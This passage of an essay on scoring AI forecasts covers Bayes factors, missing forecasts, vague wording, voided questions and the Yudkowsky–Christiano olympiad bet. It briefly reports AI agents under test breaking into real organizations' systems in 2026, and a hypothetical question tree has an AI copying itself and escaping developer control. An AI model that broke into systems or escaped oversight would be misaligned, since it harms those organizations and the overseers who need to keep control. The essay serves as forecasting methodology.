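In the five-question ledger, camp A finished with −4.46 bits and camp B with −6.12. A third camp that never answered would score zero, which corresponds to a likelihood of 1, and would beat camp A by a factor of 22 and camp B by a factor of 69. This scoring treats every missing forecast as a 100% forecast of whatever happened. A statistical model can't benefit from missing forecasts, because the chain rule multiplies one factor for every outcome, and if any factor is missing, the model has no marginal likelihood for the whole data set.

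Dividing each total by the number of questions answered doesn't solve the problem, because a camp can answer only the easy ones. Suppose ten of twenty questions have nearly obvious answers, and both camps give those answers 95%. Camp B stops there. Camp A also tries the ten hard questions, gives 70% to the answer it thinks likelier, and is right seven times. Camp B's average is −0.07 bits per question and camp A's is −0.48. But the camps tied on every question they both answered, and on the hard ones camp A scored better than someone who always said 50%.

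### Scoring only shared questions

The simplest fix is to compare the camps only on questions both answered. In the example above, this gives a Bayes factor of 1, which seems right.

A camp that believes its own probability has one less reason to stay silent, because it expects to gain on any question where its rival's probability is different. On the second question of the ledger, camp B gave the event 20% and camp A gave it 40%. If 20% was right, camp B's expected gain was 0.13 bits. A camp that declines such a question may not have worked out a probability, may not trust the one it has, or may care more about avoiding an embarrassing miss than about the expected gain.

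A camp that skips questions is unlikely to gain strong evidence against an accurate rival, as long as it decides to skip before the answer is known. A skipped question leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, so Ville's inequality still holds. If camp A's forecasts are the true probabilities, a selective camp B has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever leading by a factor of 20. But camp B can hide its weaknesses by avoiding subjects it understands poorly, and once it is ahead it can stop answering and keep its lead.

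With three or more camps, the comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose camp A gives the outcome of one question twice the probability that camp B does, and camp C skips that question. Camp B beats camp C by the same factor on a question that camp A skips, and camp C beats camp A by the same factor on a question that camp B skips. No set of posterior probabilities for the three camps fits all these results.

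### Leaving a silent camp's weight unchanged

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they combined the forecasts of many programs. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) discuss sorting news articles into categories such as politics and sports, using about 100,000 simple predictors. Each one makes a forecast only when a particular word appears in the article. Freund and colleagues call such predictors specialists, which are "awake" when they make a forecast and "asleep" when they don't.

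Their method gives each specialist a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For camps, the weight is the reader's current probability that the camp is the best of those under comparison. Let w be a camp's weight before a question, p the probability it gave to what happened, and E the set of camps that answered. The new weight is

$$w_i' = \begin{cases} w_i\,\dfrac{p_i}{\bar p} & \text{if camp } i \text{ answered} \\[2ex] w_i & \text{if it did not} \end{cases} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar p = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} w_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j \in E} w_j}$$

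Here p̄ is the weighted average probability that the camps in E gave to the outcome. A camp in E gains weight if its own probability was above p̄ and loses weight if it was below. The combined weight of the camps in E stays the same, so a camp that didn't answer keeps its weight. This is equivalent to assigning the forecast p̄ to each camp that didn't answer and then doing an ordinary Bayesian update on all the camps.

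For example, just before the last question in the two-camp ledger, a reader who began with even odds gives camp A a weight of 61.2% and camp B 38.8%. Camp A gave 40% to the correct answer, no, and camp B gave it 20%. The weighted average is 32.2%, so camp A's weight rises to 61.2% × 0.4/0.322, or about 76%. If camp B had stayed silent, the average would have been camp A's 40%, and camp A's weight would have remained at 61.2%.

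With only two camps, this is the same as scoring shared questions, but with a third camp the methods differ. Suppose camps A, B and C have equal weights. Camp A gives an event 80%, camp C gives it 40%, camp B gives no forecast, and the event happens. The average forecast is 60%, so camp A rises to 44%, camp C falls to 22% and camp B stays at 33%. Camp A leads camp B by 4 to 3 because of a question that camp B never answered.

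The weights always add up to 1, so they can't produce the circle of contradictory results. If the winner says 80% and the loser 40% on each question in that circle, the final weights are 33% for camp A, 32% for camp B and 35% for camp C. Camp C comes out slightly ahead only because its win came last. If the first question were asked last, camp A would be ahead. The order can matter because the forecast credited to a silent camp depends on the other camps' weights at the time.

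Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, prove that the limit on how far a panel's weighted average can fall behind any member is still ln N nats when the members are N specialists, who forecast on only some questions, provided each specialist is compared with the average only on the questions that specialist answered. A reader who uses the weighted average of two camps' forecasts will therefore never fall more than one bit behind either camp on the questions that camp chose to answer.

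This guarantee helps someone who needs good forecasts, but it is little help in judging whether a silent camp deserves its weight. If a camp never answers, there are no occasions on which to compare its forecasts, so the guarantee is vacuous. The camp would still have its starting weight after a thousand questions.

### Filling in the missing forecast

If a camp didn't make a forecast, someone else could supply one. The crudest rule is to count a missing forecast as 50%, which works badly when most events are unlikely. If camp A gives 2% to each of five such events and none of them happens, it beats a silent rival by a factor of about 29, although the rival would probably have said 2% as well. A better substitute is the median forecast of a general crowd, such as users of the forecasting website Metaculus. Camp A then gains on a silent rival only when its forecasts score better than the crowd's.

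Neither rule estimates what the camp actually thinks. An outsider could read the camp's writings and estimate the probability it would have given, but someone who already knows the answer can bias the estimate in either direction. The organizers should therefore publish their estimate before the question closes and let the camp replace it. If the camp still doesn't respond, it has little basis for objecting to the estimate later.

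Paul Christiano did something similar before his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the mathematical olympiad. Yudkowsky had given a probability of "at least 16%", and Christiano invited him to name a higher figure before treating it as exactly 16%, in the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. A higher figure would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if the outcome was yes and Christiano more if it was no, but Yudkowsky didn't name one.

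The choice of rule matters most when a camp skips exactly the questions on which it would have done badly. This would be the case if camp B had skipped questions 1, 3 and 5 of the ledger, the three on which camp A gave the outcome more probability.

| Treatment of camp B's three missing forecasts | Bayes factor for camp A |
|---|---|
| Add nothing to camp B's total | 0.19 |
| Score only shared questions, or leave the weights unchanged | 0.75 |
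| Count each as 50% | 1.51 |
| Use an outsider's estimates of 55%, 70% and 70% | 1.64 |
| Use what camp B really believed (50%, 60% and 80%) | 3.15 |

Scoring only the shared questions makes camp B the winner by 4 to 3. The outsider's estimates are each off by 5 to 10 percentage points, which removes about half of camp A's true lead, but camp A still correctly comes out ahead. Worse estimates could do more harm than leaving the questions out. The organizers could report the result for shared questions as the main figure, alongside the range that plausible estimates of the missing forecasts would give.

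### One question from a long debate

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding questions to bet on, even though both were willing to look. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including where AI companies' profits would come from and how often measurable trends would break. Yudkowsky answered that both of them would probably forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. They ended up with only the olympiad question.

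Christiano thought this was a poor test of the dispute because it mostly measured his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He believed many other questions had more to do with how abruptly AI would advance, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find one they disagreed on.

Yudkowsky pointed out that he had named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. They included the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ended, and somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth but saw a practical problem, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, in which case he would collect just before it did.

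Yudkowsky's one bit, which moves a reader from even odds to 67%, depends on which of Christiano's forecasts is scored. Christiano first said less than 4%, which would have given Yudkowsky at least two bits. He raised it to 8% after looking up old problems and the scores needed for a medal, without seeing any new AI results. The procedure described earlier scores the last forecast before a question closes, so it uses the 8%.

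The score also depended on the bet's exact terms. Yudkowsky had referred to an AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that year's contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would probably have said 10% if developers had until the end of the year to try the 2025 problems. The bet would then have counted for 0.68 bits.

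In the same comment, he said he would concede if an AI built before 15 July 2025 solved enough of that year's problems for a gold medal, with no partial credit and 4.5 hours for each day's problems. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report whichever one succeeded, which would have been another form of selective answering.

OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that OpenAI's and Google's models both scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems but not the sixth.

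Only Christiano gave numbers for two related questions. He put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the contests, which his definition usually takes to be the sixth. If the missed sixth problem settles this as a no, he was right, but he gets no credit under a rule that scores only shared questions, because Yudkowsky gave no forecast. Assigning Yudkowsky 8% would give Christiano only 0.06 bits. Christiano also guessed 20% for a bronze or silver medal, and said that Yudkowsky would earn no credit for one unless he made his own prediction. Google DeepMind reported silver-medal performance in July 2024, so by that rule Yudkowsky missed a chance to gain credit.

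The one shared question wasn't a random sample of the disagreement either. Christiano blamed his low forecast partly on "adverse selection from Eliezer picking the thing he most disagreed with". This doesn't change the Bayes factor for the question, because both men gave their numbers in advance. But if one side looks through everything its rival has said and challenges the weakest claim, winning that bet is less informative about the rest of the rival's view.

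The result may also have been less informative about AI than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* observes that the five problems the models solved were all significantly easier than the hardest one solved by AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system. The same models could have scored differently on a different mix of problems.

### Is silence a fault?

Some critics think that people who make strong claims about AI should have a public forecasting record. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, declines to say when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. For Jotto999, a real record requires forecasts that were registered in advance, included probabilities, and were clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, with enough of them to rule out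 luck or cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had publicly mocked Metaculus forecasters for updating slowly and predictably. Jotto999 wanted him to post his own forecasts there, and gave him credit for the olympiad bet and for an earlier bet with the economist Bryan Caplan.

Yudkowsky says he holds back from forecasting because he considers it harmful to think in terms of particular years, and because he fears that his stated probabilities would be worse than the intuitions behind them. Jotto999 replies that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky can't know how good his intuitions are without testing them.

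In the comments on the essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record, only to reason better about AI than most forecasters. Jotto999 accepted part of this and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought his own forecasts about advanced AI were better than those on Metaculus, but he agreed that outsiders had good reason to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky, since neither had much of a record.

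A deeper defense is that a theory can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will almost certainly melt. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that in such cases "we know where almost all paths lead". If AI is like this, a person could be confident of catastrophe without predicting next year's benchmark results better than anyone else.

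A camp whose theory implies nothing distinctive about the next few years can coherently adopt the general forecast for them. This fits the rule that a camp's weight stays the same when it makes no forecast. The camp neither gains nor loses when those years turn out as most people expected, and it can't later cite them in its favor. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that if they really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterwards that the world had looked the way he said it would.

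The defense doesn't justify refusing to give any number. Someone who doesn't know which lottery ticket will win can still give every ticket the same small probability. A theory about an end state also often has some implications for the path. The physics that predicts an ice cube will melt also predicts that it will be smaller after one minute. Similarly, Yudkowsky listed events that were more likely on Christiano's view than on his, which shows that his theory implied some paths were less likely than others. The difficulty was that questions about those events would take too long to resolve.

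A rule that never penalizes silence puts the camp that does make forecasts at a disadvantage. If Christiano had predicted a hundred near-term events well and Yudkowsky had predicted none, the odds between them wouldn't have changed. Also comparing each camp with a general crowd would give Christiano some credit, because a reader could see that he had beaten well-informed people who didn't share his theory.

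### Judging old debates

Without registered forecasts, people argue over who was less surprised. Yudkowsky has said that events made him look better than the economist Robin Hanson, whom he once debated on whether a small group could use AI to take over the world very quickly. In the comments on Jotto999's essay, Zack Davis offered an example in Yudkowsky's favor. Hanson had expected AIs that could use CYC, a hand-built database of knowledge, well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, and large language models seem to have refuted this. But Davis added that such comparisons aren't a forecasting record. Explaining afterwards why events were less surprising on one view is not much harder than defending that view in the first place.

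Christiano agreed that Hanson had done badly on several issues, but thought the idea of nine people taking over the world had become even less plausible since the debate, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He said that about 30 people had worked at OpenAI when it released the language model GPT-2, and he expected teams of around ten to keep advancing the field. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he said he had also expected large teams to make major contributions. Nobody had stated a probability for the size of the next leading team, so no one can calculate how strong this evidence was.

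Critics can also be selective. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) criticizes Yudkowsky's past predictions. In a discussion of it, Garfinkel explained that he collected his examples after reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and forming the impression that the record was worse than he had realized. He acknowledged that readers needed to know this to judge how representative the examples were. Fixing a list of questions in advance would prevent both a person's admirers and their critics from choosing which statements count.

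### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested by their developers broke into the computer systems of real organizations. Someone worried about AI can easily describe this as the loss of control they had been warning about, and a skeptic can describe it as the result of badly secured tests. Both accounts may be sincere, but neither can be scored unless its proponent recorded a probability before the break-ins.

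The forecasts that Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded for their bet concern mathematics contests, and none covers an event of this kind. Suppose that in 2025 one camp had given 20% to an AI agent breaking into an outside organization's systems during a test by the end of 2026, and the other had given 5%. The break-ins would have favored the first camp by a factor of 4, or two bits, twice as much as the olympiad question did. A camp that can produce a dated forecast like this should get credit for it, provided it also produces its other forecasts from the same period, including those that failed.

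## Forecasts that cannot be scored

A log score needs a stated probability and an answer that both sides accept, and many published forecasts about AI lack at least one of these. Some still yield a range of likelihoods. Others contain useful information about AI but can't be used to judge which camp predicted better.

### Words instead of numbers

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2027. A two-year scorecard on the essay, also titled *Situational Awareness*, lists this next to numerical forecasts, such as the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of about 28% for AGI by 2030. A reader could take "strikingly plausible" to mean 20% or 70%. Another of the essay's claims could be read narrowly or broadly, and the scorecard uses the broader reading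 because Aschenbrenner's policy conclusions depended on it.

Intelligence agencies have long known about this problem. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 report that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the phrase for probability. They mostly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about the other phrases.

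Official definitions of "likely" differ too, so they don't settle what the word means. US intelligence analysts are supposed to use it for probabilities of 55% to 80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 66% to 100%.

Suppose camp A called ten events "likely", all ten happened, and the word could have meant anything from 55% to 90%. Camp A's likelihood is then somewhere between 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. These differ by a factor of about 138, which is more than Jeffreys required for decisive evidence. Whether this matters depends on what camp B said:

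| Camp B's forecast for each event | Bayes factor for A if "likely" meant 55% | Bayes factor for A if it meant 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24 | 3,325 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 357 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 12 |

If camp B said 40%, the evidence strongly favors camp A on any reading, and a reader who started with even odds should now give camp A a probability of at least 96%. If camp B said 50%, camp A is still ahead, but the margin could be trivial or enormous. If camp B said 70%, either camp could be ahead.

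If a range of Bayes factors lies entirely on one side of 1, it shows which camp predicted better, but a reader's conclusion also depends on the prior odds. Even in the first row of the table, someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against camp A would finish anywhere from 41 to 1 against it to 3.3 to 1 in its favor.

If only seven of the ten events happen and "likely" meant the same thing each time, the likelihood is uncertain by a factor of only 4.6, because 55% and 90% both fit the result worse than 70% does. But people don't use words that consistently. If camp A might have meant 90% for some events and 55% for others, the factor grows to nearly 2,900. Asking the camp for numbers before the outcomes are known removes this uncertainty. If asked afterwards, the camp may remember having meant 90% for its successes and 55% for its failures.

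### No deadline

In early 2025, OpenAI published a safety report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The company wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross this threshold "in the near future". *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quotes the passage while reviewing a survey about that year's AI progress.

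A forecast like this can be confirmed but not refuted. If OpenAI's models had not crossed the threshold by 2026, the company could have said that the near future wasn't over. OpenAI raised its rating for biological risk to "High" in 2025, but it's still unclear how much credit the forecast deserves. Suppose that in each month before the models cross the threshold, they are equally likely to cross it. If "near" implied an average wait of six months, the chance of crossing within a year was 86%, about three times the 28% chance if it implied three years.

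A camp can avoid this by giving probabilities for several dates. If it gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, and the event happens in 2027 or 2028, the camp's likelihood is the difference, 30%. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the camp's likelihood is 40%.

### Measures that change

A forecast with a deadline still can't be scored if nobody agrees on what would fulfill it. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance under a more precise definition, which an outsider had to write. Anthropic never agreed to be judged by that definition.

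Even a precise question can lose its meaning if someone changes the measure it relies on. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Four of its questions asked whether OpenAI would report certain risk ratings by the end of 2025 under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The framework rated each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical before safeguards were applied.

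In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework. It replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with a narrower one for biological and chemical abilities, and it dropped the persuasion category. The company planned to deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools.

| Risk | Rating the question asked about | Median forecast | Status in May 2025 | Final answer |
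|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High or higher | 30% | Expected to be ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | Expected to be ambiguous | Void |

The rewrite did not affect the first two questions because OpenAI's models had already reached those ratings. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule the other two ambiguous. But in its analysis of the final results, Epoch AI lists the biological and chemical question as a yes and argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of High. That definition included giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field.

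That is a reasonable ruling, though not the only possible one. The question was about what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI no longer reported on the old category. Metaculus hosted a question with the same wording, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, which in July 2026 still showed a 10% forecast and no answer. Sources also disagree about the starting ratings. Binksmith and colleagues list the latest model as medium for cybersecurity and low for chemical and biological risks, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. Epoch AI's version makes more sense, since there would be little reason to ask whether cybersecurity would reach medium if it already had.

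If camp A had said 30% and camp B 10%, resolving the question as yes would multiply the odds by 3 in favor of camp A, voiding it would leave them unchanged, and resolving it as no would multiply them by about 1.3 in favor of camp B. The referee's decision could therefore matter more than most of the other questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland, a member of the group, was in charge of these decisions and chose the scoring method. Some of his colleagues were competing, and he kept his own name off the leaderboard. A contest between camps would need a referee with no colleagues in either camp.

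### When is it safe to void a question?

Voiding a question sets its Bayes factor to 1. This is harmless if the decision to void it has nothing to do with the answer, but can bias the comparison if it does.

Suppose camp B's forecast of 20% is exactly right and camp A says 40%. A yes multiplies camp A's factor by 2 and a no multiplies it by 0.75, so the expected factor is 1, as Ville's inequality requires. Now suppose the question survives if the answer is yes but becomes void if it is no. The expected factor rises to

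$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

After 20 such questions, camp A's expected Bayes factor would be about 38, although camp B was right every time. This could happen without dishonesty. A company might announce a dangerous ability promptly when it finds one, but drop the test if it never does.

The organizers could instead make "void" a third answer. A camp might say 30% yes, 50% no and 20% void. One of the three must happen, so every question produces an ordinary likelihood. No camp can then gain from having a question dropped, but the camps also have to forecast how companies will behave, which may have little to do with their dispute.

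### Corrected benchmarks

Benchmarks can change even after a question has closed. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a new version on 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 42% of the set and left 338 problems.

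The AI Digest survey asked for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025, and the organizers settled on 40.7%, which was the score on the old version of the problems. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, so the same model might score higher on the corrected version. Suppose the survey had asked whether any model would reach 45%, and camp A gave this a 60% probability and camp B 30%. The 40.7% score would make the answer no, which favors camp B by a factor of 1.75. If a model reached 45% on the corrected version, the answer would be yes, which favors camp A by a factor of 2.

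Another benchmark, OSWorld, tests whether AI can carry out tasks on a computer. Computer science students scored 72.4% on it. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the best AI score for 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%. This smaller revision would have changed the answer to a question about whether AI would match the students from no to yes.

The simplest rule is to name the benchmark version in advance and use the published score on a fixed date, even if it contains errors. This gives a genuine likelihood for the published score, but not for the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, so a camp that predicted the ability correctly could lose because of a faulty answer key. If the organizers reopen questions whenever someone finds an error, they get closer to testing what the camps disagree about, but both camps will have reason to search for errors in the questions they lost.

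Forecasts about real events can also be hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who had predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a series of AI proofs she decided she had been wrong, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Conditions that never come about

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In summer 2026, the project clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. One of its forecasters gave 60% to an Automated Coder by January 2030 under this assumption. If a government slows development before then and no such system appears, his forecast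 cannot be scored. People may also find it hard to agree on whether the assumption held, because companies and governments can slow development by any amount.

A conditional forecast still gives a likelihood when its condition is met. But the chain rule multiplies that likelihood by the probability of the condition, so a camp that doesn't also give that probability has left out part of its view.

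Asking about the condition as a separate question ensures that something can be scored whether or not the condition holds. Suppose camp A gives a 50% chance that no government slows AI before 2030, and a 60% chance of an Automated Coder if none does. Camp B gives 80% and 20%. If a government slows AI, the conditional forecasts are void, but the forecasts of the condition still favor camp A by a factor of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If no government slows AI and an Automated Coder arrives, the conditional forecasts favor camp A by a factor of 3 and the forecasts of the condition favor camp B by a factor of 1.6, so the combined factor is about 1.9 in favor of camp A.

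A further problem arises when the condition and the danger are linked. Governments are more likely to intervene after frightening incidents, so forecasts that assume no intervention would be scored mainly in worlds where AI had seemed safe enough to leave alone. A camp that expected both the incidents and the intervention could rarely show that its conditional forecasts were right.

### A scenario without probabilities

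*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research, reach superintelligence within about a year, and lose control of it in one of two endings. It contains many checkable predictions but doesn't give a probability for most of them.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They did not mean it to be probable as a whole. He put perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals that the scenario gives its AIs. If a story contained 50 details, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all 50 came true would be about one in 56 million. A vague rival story would have a far higher chance of coming true simply because it contains fewer details.

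The team also didn't build the story by choosing the most likely event at each step. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A story built that way would always leave the event out, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%. Lifland said the team never worked out precisely what it was trying to optimize, so nobody can infer an event's probability from its inclusion in the story.

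AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts overall AI progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

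The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the team averaged over categories to keep those seven from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the pace is 104% of one trajectory from the team's model but 66% of the one originally shown on its graph, which contained an error.

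The summer 2026 update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the team removed the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The group uses the result to adjust its forecasts, and projects that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stays at 75%.

This is a sensible way to revise a timeline, but a pace only measures how far the outcome was from the prediction. Calculating a likelihood also requires the probability the forecaster gave to a gap of that size, which the scenario doesn't include. Kokotajlo, its lead author, had already moved his median to a later year by the time it was published, so a pace below 100% may have been roughly what he expected.

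Suppose each side had stated a bell curve for the pace with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, centered on 100% for the scenario's supporters and 30% for a group of skeptics. A pace of 65% is halfway between the centers, so the Bayes factor is 1. A pace of 75% favors the supporters by a factor of about 5.8, and 84% by about 28. These paces come from three ways of averaging the same 15 predictions, so the choice of method would greatly change the conclusion. Forecasters who want a likelihood from a scenario need to publish both the curve and the method of averaging before the results come in.

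Others have graded such predictions more informally. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and judged that progress was only about a month behind. The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions, and counted two hits, five partials and three misses among its latest ten. Such a tally gives a hit on something everyone expected the same weight as a hit on something unlikely, so two forecasters can have the same hit rate and very different likelihoods.

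Some of the scenario's most important claims can't be graded, even informally. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can yet measure whether a model is "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

### An outcome that leaves nobody to score it

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The median forecast for 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. A scorer can only ever record "no" as the answer, because nobody is likely to be scoring forecasts if the population has fallen below 5,000.

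This makes the log score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p and announces q. The score is ln(1 − q) if humanity survives, and there is no score if it doesn't, so the expected score is

$$(1-p)\,\ln(1-q)$$

This is highest when q is zero, whatever p is. Someone nearly certain of extinction would still do best by announcing 0%.

The forecasts still assign probabilities to survival to 2100, so survival would favor the superforecasters over the experts by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Some philosophers would object that survivors can't treat their own survival as evidence, because they could not have observed anything else. Others reply that survival was still less probable on the more pessimistic view. The dispute matters little here because the factor is so close to 1.

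The one-sidedness matters more if people keep score over a long period. Suppose the real risk of extinction is 10% in every decade, camp A says 10%, and camp B says 0%. After five decades, any surviving scorer will find camp B ahead by a factor of 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.7, although camp A was right. There is also a 41% chance that no scorer survives, in which case camp B's likelihood is zero. Averaged over both outcomes, the Bayes factor for camp B over camp A is exactly 1, so it is biased only if we leave out the cases where nobody survives.

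A forecast of a disaster that leaves survivors can be scored whether or not the disaster happens. The tournament also asked whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2.13% and the experts put it at 12%, so a yes would favor the experts by a factor of 5.6. For 2030, the figures were 0.01% and 0.35%. The 2030 question will be settled soon, but if the answer is no, as both groups expect, the Bayes factor will be only 1.003 in favor of the superforecasters.

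### Predicting other people's forecasts

The tournament's organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best scored highest.

Participants with high scores were less worried about extinction from AI. The top fifth of superforecasters gave it a median probability of 0.088% by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for experts overall.

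Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast short-range events well. If that extends to the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters may have done better at reciprocal scoring because they know what their friends think. They are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, and they were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters but only about as good at predicting experts.

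A reciprocal score measures how well someone predicts other forecasters' answers, so it isn't a likelihood for the event. Suppose someone finds a good reason to put the risk at 10% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. They will expect the best score from predicting 0.4%, and their finding won't improve that score unless the other participants know about it too. If everyone in a group makes the same mistake, the highest scores still go to those who best predict the group's answer.

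The method could produce a different kind of likelihood if each participant gave a probability for every range in which the group's median might fall. The organizers could score those forecasts as usual, and the Bayes factor would show who understood the group better. It might be useful to know whether skeptics can predict what concerned people think, but a skeptic could learn to do this very well in a few weeks of reading and still be wrong about AI.

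### Conditional question trees

Forecasters can also connect a distant question to ones that will be settled sooner. They choose a near-term event and give its probability, along with the probability of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. Each outcome can lead to a question about a further event, so the questions form a tree.

The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI by 2070 form one branch of such a tree. That assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The arrival of AGI would therefore not bring the two groups much closer together, since the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

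The numbers also provide a check on consistency. If AGI brings a 1% risk of extinction and the total risk is 0.225%, the probability of AGI by 2070 can't be more than 22.5%. A single forecaster who gave both numbers and also expected AGI by 2070 would contradict themselves. Medians can break this rule, though, as in the earlier example of a three-member panel, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

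A tree yields a likelihood for as far as events have gone. Here is an imaginary one:

| Question | Camp A | Camp B | Factor for A if yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, will testers find that an AI can copy itself to other computers without help? | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| If so, will such an AI escape its developer's control by 2035? | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| If both happen, will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 50% | 2% | 25 |

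If the first two answers are yes, the Bayes factor is 8 in favor of camp A, and it is as valid as any other. If the first answer is no, the factor is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 in favor of camp B, and the other two forecasts become void. Voiding them causes no bias, because it happens before anyone knows what the later answers would have been.

The last row remains untested in both cases. Two camps could agree on every earlier question and still disagree by a factor of 25 about what happens next. A tree filled in honestly at least shows where they disagree. If most of the disagreement is in the last row, scoring the earlier questions can't settle it, but the camps can look for another event between 2035 and 2100 on which their forecasts differ.

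## Whether near-term accuracy supports a view about catastrophe

Suppose one camp forecasts AI better than the other for several years. Anyone who concludes that its estimate of catastrophe deserves more trust is relying on three premises:

1. The camps give different probabilities for events that can be scored soon.
2. Those probabilities differ because the camps' views on catastrophe differ.
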